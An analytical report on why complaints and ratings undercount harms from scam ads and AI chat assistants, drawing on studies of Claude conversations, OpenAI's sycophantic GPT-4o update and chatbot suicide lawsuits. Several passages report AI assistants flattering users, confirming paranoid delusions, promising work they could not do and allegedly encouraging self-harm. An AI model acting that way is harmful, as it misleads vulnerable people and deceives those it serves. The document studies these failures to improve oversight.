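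Meta's targets suggest a much smaller improvement than 58%. Meta estimated that ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods brought in 10.1% of its revenue in 2024, and it planned to cut that share to 7.3% within a year. Its total revenue was $164.5 billion in 2024 and, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), more than $200 billion in 2025. If 7.3% of the 2025 revenue came from such ads, the amount they brought in would have fallen from about $16.6 billion to at least $14.6 billion, a drop of at most about 12%.

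This comparison is rough. The targets covered more than scams, and Meta calls the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. Meta also started charging suspected fraudsters more, so the number of scam ads could have fallen faster than the revenue from them. Still, the gap is large enough that fewer scams may not be the whole explanation.

Better targeting could account for some of it. People who report an ad as a scam have usually recognized the scam. Victims often find out only weeks later, when their money doesn't come back. By then the ad has gone from their feed, and contacting the bank or the police seems more useful than reporting the ad. The number of reports therefore probably depends more on how many skeptical people saw the scam ads than on how many people were cheated.

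When an audience is already well targeted, a small further change can halve the number of reports. In the slimming-pill example, raising the share of exposures that go to receptive users from 80% to about 95% would cut complaints by 58%, while harms per million exposures would rise from 164,000 to about 190,000. These rates are made up, and there is no evidence that Meta's scam ads follow them.

One of Meta's measures against scams could have this side effect. Since 2024, its "penalty bids" have made suspected fraudsters pay more to win an ad auction. Suppose the pill company's ad is worth 40 cents when the viewer is keen and 6 cents when the viewer is lukewarm, and a rival's ad is worth 5 cents for both, so the pill ad wins both auctions. If a penalty halves its value, it still wins the keen viewer at 20 cents but loses the lukewarm one at 3 cents. The ad reaches fewer people, as Meta intended,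 but those who still see it are the most likely to buy, so reports would probably fall by more than harm.

Stone said that in the months after Meta introduced penalty bids, testing showed that scam reports fell and advertising revenue fell slightly. The drop in reports could reflect fewer scams or a narrower audience for scam ads. The newsletter Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questioned how much to celebrate the decline when Meta's staff say the company fails to act on so many valid reports.

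People have had reasons to give up on reporting harmful content. In December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to give users adequate tools for reporting scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). A few days earlier, Meta had agreed to make illegal content easier to report. Users in the EU will reach the reporting tools in two clicks, instead of the current 11 to 20, and Meta will remove messages suggesting that they consult a lawyer first, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Meta has four months to make the changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

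However, a form that has always been tedious can explain why reports are low, but not why they fell. For discouragement to explain the fall, more people must have given up during those 18 months, for example because their earlier scam reports had achieved nothing. That could happen gradually, though the only available figure for ignored reports dates from 2023, and Meta was trying to improve on it. The new EU tools may provide a partial test. If reports jump while Meta's other measures stay the same, the size of the jump will give some idea of how many reports the old process deterred.

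Other measures show little sign of a fall as large as 58%, although none of them measures exactly the same thing. The Commission's preliminary findings describe millions of deceptive ads with billions of views in the EU, and a risk that stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Meta rejects the findings, and told the Associated Press that it had taken down 159 million ads in the past year. That number is hard to interpret by itself, because removals can rise when a company gets better at finding fraudulent ads or when fraudsters submit more of them.

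Xcelcor's *What did the EU find about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram?* (2026) cites US Federal Trade Commission figures showing that reported losses to scams that began on social media rose from $260 million in 2020 to $2.1 billion in 2025, with more lost on Facebook than on any other platform. These figures also depend on complaints, though from people who say they lost money. They cover messages and fake profiles as well as ads, and Meta could have improved near the end of the five years even though losses rose over the whole period.

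Meta's staff have already estimated how many high-risk scam ads it shows each day. If Meta published that estimate for the beginning and end of the 18 months, outsiders could check whether the ads had fallen as fast as the reports, which would largely settle the question. As Platformer points out, no platform publishes how common scams are.

### Dark ads and the people who can see them

Outsiders can't easily make that estimate, because only the recipients of dark ads see them in their feeds. Meta's Ad Library, a public database of Facebook and Instagram ads that anyone can search by keyword, is a partial remedy. In principle, regulators can search it without waiting for a complaint, and they have used it to find scams that weren't targeted at them.

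Reuters reports that Meta learned to do well on this test. When regulators in Japan grew worried about scam ads, Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people there most often searched for in the library. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, with none on its last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing. Internal documents describe the aim as changing the "prevalence perception" of scams, and Meta went on to use the method in other countries.

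Stone called it disingenuous to suggest that this was misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Each deletion did remove a real scam ad, but the searches were then no longer a fair sample. Scam ads that used less obvious keywords were as likely as before to reach their targets, while the results that regulators looked at contained a much smaller share of scams than the rest of the ads.

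Enforcement in one place can also move dark ads elsewhere. When Taiwan required platforms to verify every advertiser, scam ads there fell sharply. Meta's experiments found that its system then showed many of the blocked ads more often to people in other countries, and an internal document noted that the harm would move with them. The ad auction automatically spent the advertisers' budgets wherever it still could. Taiwan's regulators would see the rule succeed, but regulators in the countries with additional victims might not learn that anything had changed.

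Researchers need recipients' help to find out who receives such ads. Andrejevic and colleagues' early trial of data donation was a forerunner of the Australian Ad Observatory, which uses the same kind of browser extension. Researchers have used data donated by the Observatory's volunteers to study alcohol, gambling and scam advertising as recipients see it.

A single alcohol or gambling ad is often legal, and a stranger who looked it up in an ad library would have no reason to complain. The harm can come from repetition. Thirty betting ads in a week affect a man who is trying to stop gambling differently from someone who places one bet a year, and only his feed contains all thirty. The UK's advertising regulator now scans ads in bulk, which can catch a misleading claim but can't easily reveal that many of the ads went to the same person.

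Volunteers are less suited to measuring scams. People who install a research tool to monitor advertising probably know more about ads than most people and are less likely to click on a fake investment offer. If clicking brings more scam ads, volunteers will receive fewer of them than the people who lose money. A browser extension also can't record what someone sees in the Facebook app on a phone. Donated ads can therefore prove that a particular scam reached somebody, but a count of them will probably be too low, as with complaints, because the people most likely to be cheated are not the ones sending in the evidence.

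## Chat assistants in use: conversation logs and user ratings

A company that runs a chat assistant stores its users' conversations, so it can find out what they see without recruiting volunteers. Some users also rate answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which lets the company check whether people complain about the conversations most likely to harm them. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues did this for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and found that people rated the riskier conversations more favorably than average. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

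### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma and colleagues looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead someone to believe something false (reality distortion), make value judgments that aren't really their own (value judgment distortion), or act against their own values (action distortion).

Anthropic's summary of the study illustrates the first type, reality distortion, with a user who fears that common symptoms mean a rare disease. The potential for distortion is "none" if Claude says that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, and "severe" if it confirms the diagnosis without caveats. In value judgment distortion, users let the assistant decide what is right or important, for example by asking about a partner's behavior and accepting the verdict that the partner is "toxic" and they must leave. In action distortion,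 they hand over a personal decision or the task of carrying it out, for example by sending an ex-partner a message exactly as Claude wrote it.

The sample came from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as requests to fix code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest from none to severe. Software then grouped similar cases and summarized each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's conversation.

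| Type of potential | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 210 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 2,100 | about 1 in 190 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 110 |

Even these small fractions can amount to many conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion.

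The rates of severe cases are uncertain because such cases are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms could greatly inflate them. In validation tests, over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's. But if the process wrongly graded one conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the cases counted as severe reality distortion would be false alarms. The process also missed some real cases, because its first filter discarded roughly a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

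The differences between topics are more convincing because they are large. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, as did about 5% of those about health. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations. As in Meta's study of teenagers and body image, the overall average hides higher rates in part of the sample.

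The potential for disempowerment was also higher when users showed signs of vulnerability, for example because of a bereavement or thoughts of suicide. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. The potential was also higher when users treated Claude as an authority, were emotionally attached to it, or depended on it to get through the day. The data don't show why. Claude may answer such people differently, or they may ask for more guidance.

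Most users in the risky conversations asked questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", and seldom pushed back on the answer. Reality distortion most often involved agreeing with something the user already believed, and outright invention was rare. In some severe cases, people described a technical glitch or a coincidence as evidence that relatives or intelligence services were stalking them, and Claude replied "CONFIRMED". A user whose fears have just been taken seriously, perhaps for the first time, is unlikely to give that reply a thumbs down.

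### How people rated the risky conversations

Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited period but keeps rated ones for longer. Sharma and colleagues ran the same grading process on 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave a thumbs up to 79.8% of them. For all three types, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential.

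Sharma and colleagues found a consistent pattern across topics, so the mix of topics doesn't explain the result, even if people rate advice about their relationships more generously than code that doesn't run.

A reviewer who reads only the conversations with a thumbs down can still find these risky ones, even though their ratings are above average. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 3% of rated conversations are risky and that 85% of those get a thumbs up. Risky conversations would then make up about 2.2% of the conversations with a thumbs down, so the reviewer would find plenty of them but underestimate how common they are by about a quarter. A reviewer would miss almost all of them only if hardly anyone gave them a thumbs down, as with the susceptible users in the therapy simulation.

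Ratings can do more damage if developers train on them. Sharma and colleagues tested one preference model, software that predicts which answers people would prefer and that developers use to grade answers during training. They wrote 360 conversations designed to draw a disempowering answer from an assistant, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best. Its picks were about as likely to be disempowering as the average answer, so training with it wouldn't remove such answers. This preference model was trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it didn't favor risky answers the way the raters apparently did.

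Ratings also improved while the risk appeared to grow. Thumbs-down ratings fell from 27.2% of all ratings in December 2024 to 16.3% in October 2025, a drop of 40%, so anyone who tracked only that rate would have concluded that Claude was getting better. Over roughly the same period, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025.

One innocent explanation for both trends is that Claude was probably getting better at most things. If a newer model writes code that works, fewer people give it a thumbs down for broken code, and personal conversations become a larger share of rated conversations. This can't fully explain the trends, because risk also rose within the most personal topics. But users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating it. The increase began around the time Anthropic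 released two new models, but it was gradual, and Anthropic reports that flattery has declined from one generation of its models to the next. The researchers also sampled about the same number of ratings from each month, so the data can't show whether the total number of thumbs down rose or fell.

### When people notice the consequences

Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that a user had come to believe something false or done something they regretted. In the main sample of 1.5 million conversations, they found signs of false belief in 0.048% (about 720) and of regretted or misguided action in 0.018% (about 270). They found no clear cases of someone taking on values that weren't their own.

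People who had adopted false beliefs wrote things like "you've opened my eyes". Some ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of these beliefs. In one group of about 50 such conversations, most users still held the belief and expressed no regret. In another group of similar size, people had sent messages Claude had written to family members, ex-partners or people they were dating. Many regretted it immediately, with typical comments like "I should have listened to my own intuition".

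The ratings differed in the same way. Rated conversations with signs that the person had adopted a false belief got more thumbs up than average. Those in which people had acted against their own values on Claude's advice or judgment got substantially fewer.

A likely reason is that negative feedback returns when people notice the consequences, and a bad message has consequences quickly. The ex-partner replies angrily or blocks the sender, who can then see what went wrong and whose wording it was. Someone who wrongly believes that their neighbors are spying on them gets no comparable signal, and may read the neighbors' puzzled looks as further proof. In the terms used by Felstiner and colleagues, the sender can name the injury and blame someone for it, while the person with the false belief hasn't noticed an injury.

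Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They used expressions of regret as one sign of misguided action, and people who express regret tend to give low ratings. The researchers wouldn't have counted someone who sent a message Claude wrote and was happy with the result, or someone who regretted sending it a month later and never told Claude. The finding is good evidence that people who recognize a harm often give low ratings, but it doesn't show how many harmed people ever recognize the harm.

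The ratings have other weaknesses as a measure of what people want. Someone who discovers a harm months later probably won't go back and change a thumbs up. Only some users rate anything, and they may be unusually pleased or annoyed. The researchers matched each rating to a whole conversation, so a thumbs up might be for a good recipe that came after some bad advice. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer, although the laboratory trials of flattery suggest many would have liked it less.

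The study also doesn't isolate the effect of personalization, because Sharma and colleagues graded each conversation separately and did not compare users with and without memory. Claude may have given much the same answers to anyone who asked the same leading questions. They also suggest that an assistant that remembers a person's values might distort those values less. Their results therefore support the premise that receptive people complain less, but not that the system directs harmful answers toward them.

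### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Complaints worked much better in the best-known case of flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, so agreeable that it validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI's own tests hadn't stopped the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that training for the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well on the usual tests of the model's behavior, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't include one for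 sycophancy, and the company relied on the users' ratings when it decided to release the update.

The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it thanked everyone who had spoken up.

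Users had rated the update well in the trial but complained about it a few days later. A plausible explanation is that a small trial records whether individuals like their own answers, whereas a full release lets people compare answers. Praise that feels deserved in private can seem ridiculous in a stranger's screenshot. Some people also deliberately tried to get bad answers. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who was not at risk from such an answer but pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger. ChatGPT answered, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

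If the update had turned out like the therapy simulation, the model would have flattered only the 2% of users who welcomed it most, or 10 million of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported at the time. If users had previously given a thumbs down to 20% of answers and these 10 million now gave none, the overall thumbs-down rate would have fallen from 20% to 19.6%, which would have looked like a slight improvement. The expert testers would have found nothing odd, because the model would have treated them normally. A skeptic who saw an alarming screenshot and tried the same question would have received a sensible reply, and might have concluded that the screenshot was fake.

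Discovering such a fault would probably have taken much longer than a weekend. But it might not have stayed hidden indefinitely, since friends and relatives sometimes see the chats. A tester can also imitate a susceptible user, as the person who pretended to have an eating disorder did. That works if the assistant goes by what someone says in the current conversation. It would be harder if the assistant relied on months of stored chats, because the tester would first have to build a convincing history. There is no sign that GPT-4o singled people out in this way. OpenAI found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

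OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block releases over behavior problems even when user trials look good. It also promised more personalization, including a choice of personalities and a way to steer the model with real-time feedback. People who hate flattery can then easily get rid of it. But once they do, they no longer see what the assistant tells everyone else, much as a person who reports an Instagram post sees fewer posts like it.

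### Problems that affect few users

A more serious problem with ChatGPT affected far fewer people, and OpenAI was slower to recognize it. In March 2025, the month before the flattering update, executives were getting emails from users about strange conversations that had seemed like revelations, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The company did not see how widespread such conversations were. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* explains that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching chats for signs of self-harm or distress.

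This case is an imperfect test of whether harms go unnoticed when they affect only receptive users, because OpenAI could have looked earlier and nobody has established that personalization caused the problem. Still, some of the people affected apparently wrote to the company to share a discovery, and a complaints team could easily have mistaken their emails for praise.

OpenAI already had some direct evidence about its heaviest users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. They focused on ChatGPT's voice mode and compared its heaviest users with a random selection of other users.

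Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most showed any given cue rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed the cues regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. The pattern was about the same for users who had written their own instructions for how ChatGPT should respond, so this simple form of personalization made no obvious difference.

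Phang and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with 981 people, who had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. By the end, those who used it the most socialized less with other people and had become more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how much extra time to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it. Also, more than half of the 2,539 people recruited did not complete the study. A more engaging assistant wasn't always worse, since participants who began with high emotional dependence improved more with an engaging voice than with text.

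The study did not compare emotional use with ratings or complaints, but it led safety researchers to suggest that ChatGPT should prompt people to take a break during very long sessions. According to the MIT Media Lab article, the researchers weren't sure how hard to push for this, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea made no progress until months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected. So researchers could find a problem without relying on complaints, but the company might still not act on it until people complained.

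In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* gave the company's first estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress. It estimated that in any given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users that month, so this is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

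These are estimates of how many users were in distress, and many of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT. For some, it may have been the only thing that suggested a helpline. Estimating harm would require knowing how often ChatGPT made matters worse. OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80%, depending on the problem, but it did not give the rates themselves. Meta's 58% fall in scam reports has the same gap. OpenAI's figure is more informative in one respect, because it comes from examining conversations rather than counting complaints.

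OpenAI also tested the models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. The earlier version of GPT-5, already in public use, met the guidelines in 27% of them, and the updated version in 92%. As OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* points out, the company built these tests around cases its models handled badly, so a low score doesn't mean most real conversations went wrong. The right answer isn't always clear, either. Clinicians judging whether responses were acceptable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

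OpenAI has not said how people in distress rated its inadequate responses. If it published those ratings, as Anthropic did for its risky conversations, outsiders could see whether thumbs-down ratings would have revealed the problem.

### Complaints about safer models

Removing a harmful behavior may draw more complaints from some users than the behavior did. Heavy users in OpenAI's survey were slightly more distressed than others by changes to ChatGPT's voice or personality. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, critics found it less warm. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's analysis of conversations reflected this criticism, since GPT-5's faults more often involved tone. But the analysis also found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements and responded better to signs of distress, so someone judging the two models by complaints alone could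 have wrongly preferred GPT-4o.

Sheahan's method looks for problems without relying on thumbs-down ratings. AI models identify conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then assess whether ChatGPT caused it. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in these conversations as in others. In one, it promised for hours to deliver work it couldn't do, while the user grew more and more frustrated.

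This should catch many unreported harms, and Sheahan says it also found some faults that users seemed unaware of. But it is poorly suited to finding bad answers that delight users. The people who told Claude it had opened their eyes were not in a worsening mood, at least not yet. A search that starts from unhappy users doesn't require anyone to fill in a complaint form, but it misses some of the same harms that a form would.

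### Using memory to detect risk

Memory can also help an assistant recognize danger. Someone might mention suicidal thoughts in one chat and ask an innocent-sounding question about medication in another. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was working on ways for ChatGPT to respond appropriately in the second chat.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short factual notes that a separate model writes when a conversation suggests a serious risk. ChatGPT can use these notes in later chats for a limited time. OpenAI keeps them separate from the memory that personalizes ordinary answers. In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, the notes improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

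In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes. The notes therefore don't spoil ordinary use, but OpenAI could never have learned from everyday ratings whether they worked. The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and violence toward others, so they wouldn't help someone whose false belief the assistant has gradually encouraged, or the woman with the slimming pills.

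More human attention would help in some of these cases, but it is scarce. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. Another option is to alert someone who knows the user. A private conversation has no bystanders to complain about it, but a parent who is warned about a teenager's chats can step in and can also complain to the company. This works only if the warning is sent. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covers a report that ChatGPT's safeguards had failed to send such warnings.

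## Incident databases, lawsuits and press reports

When a company misses a harmful conversation, outsiders may still hear about it through a news story, a lawsuit or an incident database. A parent, a journalist or a stranger who reads the news can report it instead of the harmed person, but someone has to come across the conversation first.

### How three databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) was inspired by aviation's shared accident records, which helped make flying safer. Specialists investigate each aviation accident, but the AIID relies mostly on published press reports, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). Anyone can submit an article through a web form, and editors review it before adding it. Most submitters have sent only one report, while a handful have sent hundreds.

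*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database, which then held 1,460 incidents. 123 named contributors had made 84% of the submissions. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read rather than searching for incidents.

AIAAIC, short for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies", also takes public submissions, which its editors check. AIAAIC's definition of an incident, quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), begins "a sudden known or unknown event (or 'trigger') that becomes public". A harm that builds up over months doesn't fit this definition well.

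The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automatic monitor of AI incidents. It takes groups of related news articles from a commercial platform, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards that could lead to incidents, and irrelevant stories. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. The software processes articles in four-day windows, so it may count one death as three incidents if the death returns to the news when the family sues and again when the company settles.

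### Where a personalized harm drops out

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a series of filters. The woman planning her wedding had an assistant that remembered she hated lectures and gave her a warm answer about slimming pills. Suppose she buys the pills and they damage her liver. The chances in this table are made up.

| Stage | What has to happen | Chance |
|---|---|---|
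| Detection | A blood test reveals the damage | 1 in 2 |
| Attribution | Someone connects it with the assistant's answer | 1 in 20 |
| Recording | The conversation survives | 1 in 2 |
| Disclosure | She shows it to someone who reports it | 1 in 10 |
| Capture | The story reaches a database | 1 in 10 |
| Scope | It fits the database's definition of an incident | 1 in 2 |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 1 chance in 16,000. In 39 out of 40 such cases, the harm either goes unnoticed or isn't traced to the assistant, so an easier submission form would make no difference. Her doctor will ask what she has been taking and blame the pills, and she may remember the assistant as the only one who was kind about her weight.

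The later stages are difficult too. The saved conversation may not include the note about lectures that made the answer warmer, so a reader might see poor advice but no sign of personalization. The user would also have to let strangers read about her body. And an editor might reasonably doubt that one overly encouraging answer counts as an incident.

Mengesha and colleagues consider an incident most likely to enter a database when a US chatbot produces something shocking, the output goes viral, and the company issues a statement. Harms are most likely to be included if they are sudden, dramatic, obviously due to AI, and suffered by English speakers with the means to make themselves heard. Harms that someone has recorded but that are hard to attribute or disclose, such as algorithmic bias that comes to light in court, have a moderate chance. Slow, subtle and widely spread harms have the lowest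 chance. For example, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country might penalize people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone noticing the pattern.

Personalization can make a harmful answer less likely to attract public attention, because a pharmacist who asks the same question about slimming pills as the user who got that answer may get a sensible reply and have nothing shocking to post.

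### What the recorded cases have in common

Li and colleagues analyzed 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. Most of the harm fell on people who weren't using the system, such as those whose faces appeared in deepfakes. The researchers conclude that users get the benefits of generative AI while other people bear most of the risk.

That may be true, but we would see the same pattern if databases missed most harms to users. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself knows that someone has wronged her and has good reason to object. Li and colleagues acknowledge that dependence, isolation and other harms that accumulate may fall largely on users and are unlikely to appear in these databases. They also cite an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI, in which most had harmed the person using the system. They attribute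 the difference to generative AI itself. It could also be partly because some harms from older systems, such as a car crash, are hard for a user to miss.

The largest study of incidents involving children has a similar problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 cases, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. About a third (447) involved sexualized images of children or other sexual exploitation, while only 79 were mainly about addiction or compulsive use. The study had a category for desensitization, but no cases were assigned to it.

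All 1,331 cases came through third parties (journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms), and none includes a child's own account. Jiao and colleagues warn that slow harms such as dependence are probably under-counted, and that their ranking describes what gets reported rather than what happens to children most often.

The gap could be large. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 12% of US teenagers said they used AI companions for emotional support. If there are roughly 20 million teenagers of the relevant age, that is about 2.4 million people. Using a companion isn't a harm, but if one in a thousand of them became dependent on it, there would be about 2,400 cases in the US alone.

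The classification can also hide dependence, because Jiao and colleagues gave each case only one code for the harm to the child. They coded the case of a 14-year-old who died after a months-long relationship with a chatbot as a loss of life, which is reasonable but leaves the dependence out of the harm totals. A separate code for what went wrong captures some of this dependence. It includes 146 cases attributed to over-reliance or to designs that make a system seem misleadingly human.

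### Who raised the alarm in the chatbot lawsuits

Lawsuits provide more detail than most database entries, though much of it comes from one side. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records, found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of October 25, 2026. The claims in these lawsuits about a chatbot's role therefore remain allegations.

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. They allege ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life, according to Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from the plaintiffs' side. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing.

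The parents of a teenager who died by suicide found his ChatGPT conversations only after his death. They searched his phone expecting to find an explanation in his text messages or on social media, according to The Shortcut's *OpenAI is being sued for wrongful death*. Instead they found thousands of pages of chats, which they say began with schoolwork and became deeply personal (LegalReader's *Parents Sue OpenAI Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). The family's lawyer said they learned of ChatGPT's role "only by chance" (CafeMom's *Parent Sue OpenAI After Teen Son Dies by Suicide*, 2025).

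Adam's own view of the assistant is harder to establish. His parents say he relied on it for companionship and guidance. According to *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* (Duffy, 2025), their complaint alleges that the assistant presented itself as "the only confidant who understood Adam" and displaced his family and friends. If so, he was unlikely to complain about it, and the people who might have complained for him knew less and less about what was happening. But he may have relied on the assistant without approving of everything it wrote, and OpenAI's records might show whether he ever gave an answer a thumbs down.

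In the best-known earlier case, also brought by a parent, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters, and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old in the study of child incidents. He had become emotionally attached to a chatbot, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025). The lawsuit alleges that the chatbot did not direct him to a helpline when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to Fortune (2025). The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Character.AI later settled lawsuits of this kind without a verdict on what the chatbot caused, and Moen records their dismissal in October 2026.

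Relatives and former partners of adult users have also raised the alarm. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) describes a woman who is trying to warn people after the death of her former partner, Austin Gordon, 40, who had allegedly become emotionally reliant on ChatGPT.

Some users do sue on their own behalf. A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to harm himself, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. He now describes those beliefs as delusions. The Claude users who still held their false beliefs had no such reason to object, and they rated their conversations favorably. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI on behalf of "families and victims", one over the death of a 15-year-old and the others over harm to mental health.

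Lawsuits reveal deaths much more readily than loneliness or mistaken beliefs, because relatives go through a person's phone after a death, but people rarely do so when a friend starts going out less. Lawsuits also miss deaths where the family couldn't unlock the phone or never thought to look. They can also overstate the role of harmful outputs, because grieving people look for a cause, and a long transcript can seem to supply one even when the person might have died anyway.

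### What a single case can prove

One authentic transcript is enough to prove that an assistant can give a dangerous answer, whatever its average test score. It can't show how often this happens, and it usually can't prove that the answer caused what followed.

A good case report can also reveal how a harm develops. Jiao and colleagues point out that in the Setzer case, no single message had to cross a safety threshold for the conversation as a whole to end in harm. This suggests testing long conversations as well as individual answers. Richards and colleagues describe a study of the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. The study identified 24 sources of risk, from technical faults to organizational and cultural problems, but it could draw on official investigations, which most AI incidents never get. When Richards and colleagues examined the AIID, only 48 of its 962 incidents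 had a tagged response, such as an acknowledgement from the developer or operator.

Lawsuits can partly make up for this by making internal documents public. Instagram's survey of bad experiences, which became a court exhibit, measured harm in a way that no collection of individual complaints could. Lawsuits can also prompt companies to act. On the day the Raines sued, Axios reported, OpenAI said it was working to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Two months later, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent.

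### Why the counts can't give rates or trends

Mengesha and colleagues compared database entries with an estimate of how often US chatbot users who sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm got a response that encouraged or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 | nearly 10 times |
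| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

The estimated share of conversations with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%, but the number of AIID entries per conversation doubled, which makes chatbots look more dangerous. Entries likely increased because the first lawsuits drew journalists' attention to the subject.

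Only six of the twelve AIID matches for 2025 concerned individual people. The others were three safety tests and three broader reports, including OpenAI's figures on suicidal users. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories from the OECD matches, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The estimate of 4 million is probably much too high. It applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot and takes its failure rates from test conversations that OpenAI chose because its models handled them badly. But even 1% of that estimate would be 40,000 such conversations in 2025, compared with 12 AIID entries. The direction of the trend is less certain than the size of this gap. With rough allowances for error, the researchers' model gave a 59% chance that more people were having these conversations while the risk in each one was falling.

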